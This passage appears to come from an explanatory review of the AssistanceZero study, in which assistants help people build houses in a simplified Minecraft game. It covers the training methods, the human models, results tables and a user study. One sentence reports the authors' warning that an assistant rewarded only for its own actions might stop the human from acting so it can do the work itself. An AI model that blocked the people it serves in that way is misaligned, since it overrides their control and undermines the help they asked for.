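*AssistanceZero* instead looks for a robot that works well with people as they are. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues first build a model of how people behave, then train an assistant to best-respond to it. This removes the coordination problem during training, but the result depends on the model of human behaviour.

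Their game is a simplified version of Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things from blocks. The human sees a plan of a house, but the assistant doesn't. Both can place and break blocks on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. The pair gains 1 point for each correct change and loses 1 for each incorrect one. There are more than 20,000 possible actions, though most aren't available at any given moment.

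Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a popular reinforcement learning method that adjusts an assistant's behaviour according to the rewards it gets. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and it earned more reward by not building. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped a little, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because it may give the assistant a reason to stop the human from acting so that it can do the work itself.

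The paper's algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero is given the rules and the winning condition, but an assistant has to predict which house the human wants and what she will do next. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to make both predictions. To predict the house, the network gives a probability for each type of block at each position on the grid. The search uses the network's predictions to estimate how useful each action would be.

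The researchers tested the assistants with a simulated human on 1,000 houses:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant did just as well when it acted without searching first, so its advantage came from better training rather than more computation at each move.

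The choice of human model mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models, using recordings of five people building houses. Models that assumed people try to maximise their reward predicted real actions very badly and built far too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best assistants were trained with a combination of the two, a simulated human that plans ahead but stays close to what real people do. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising models did worst. These results fit those of Milli and Dragan, whose pragmatic robot lost its advantage when real teachers behaved differently from its model of them.

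They also compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained more like a chatbot, which first learned to predict human actions without seeing the goal, then learned to imitate an expert human helper. With the combined human model, this assistant reduced the human's actions only from 245 to 241, while AssistanceZero reduced them to 179. They didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next step in training a chatbot, because it is hard to judge whether a single action in this game, such as a step to the left, is helpful.

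Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the chatbot-style assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They rated helpfulness from 1 to 5, giving the chatbot-style assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

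Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one example, it had built the walls one block too high. When the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others. She would have had to break that block anyway, and the assistant could infer from it how high she wanted the walls. She could send this message without giving anything up or agreeing on a code beforehand.

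The study was small and gave people only one session with each assistant, so it couldn't show whether they would learn to signal more deliberately over time. If they did, their behaviour would less closely match the model that the assistant was trained on. The assistant is the best response the researchers could find to one way of building, so people who changed how they built to suit it might do better with an assistant trained to expect the change.
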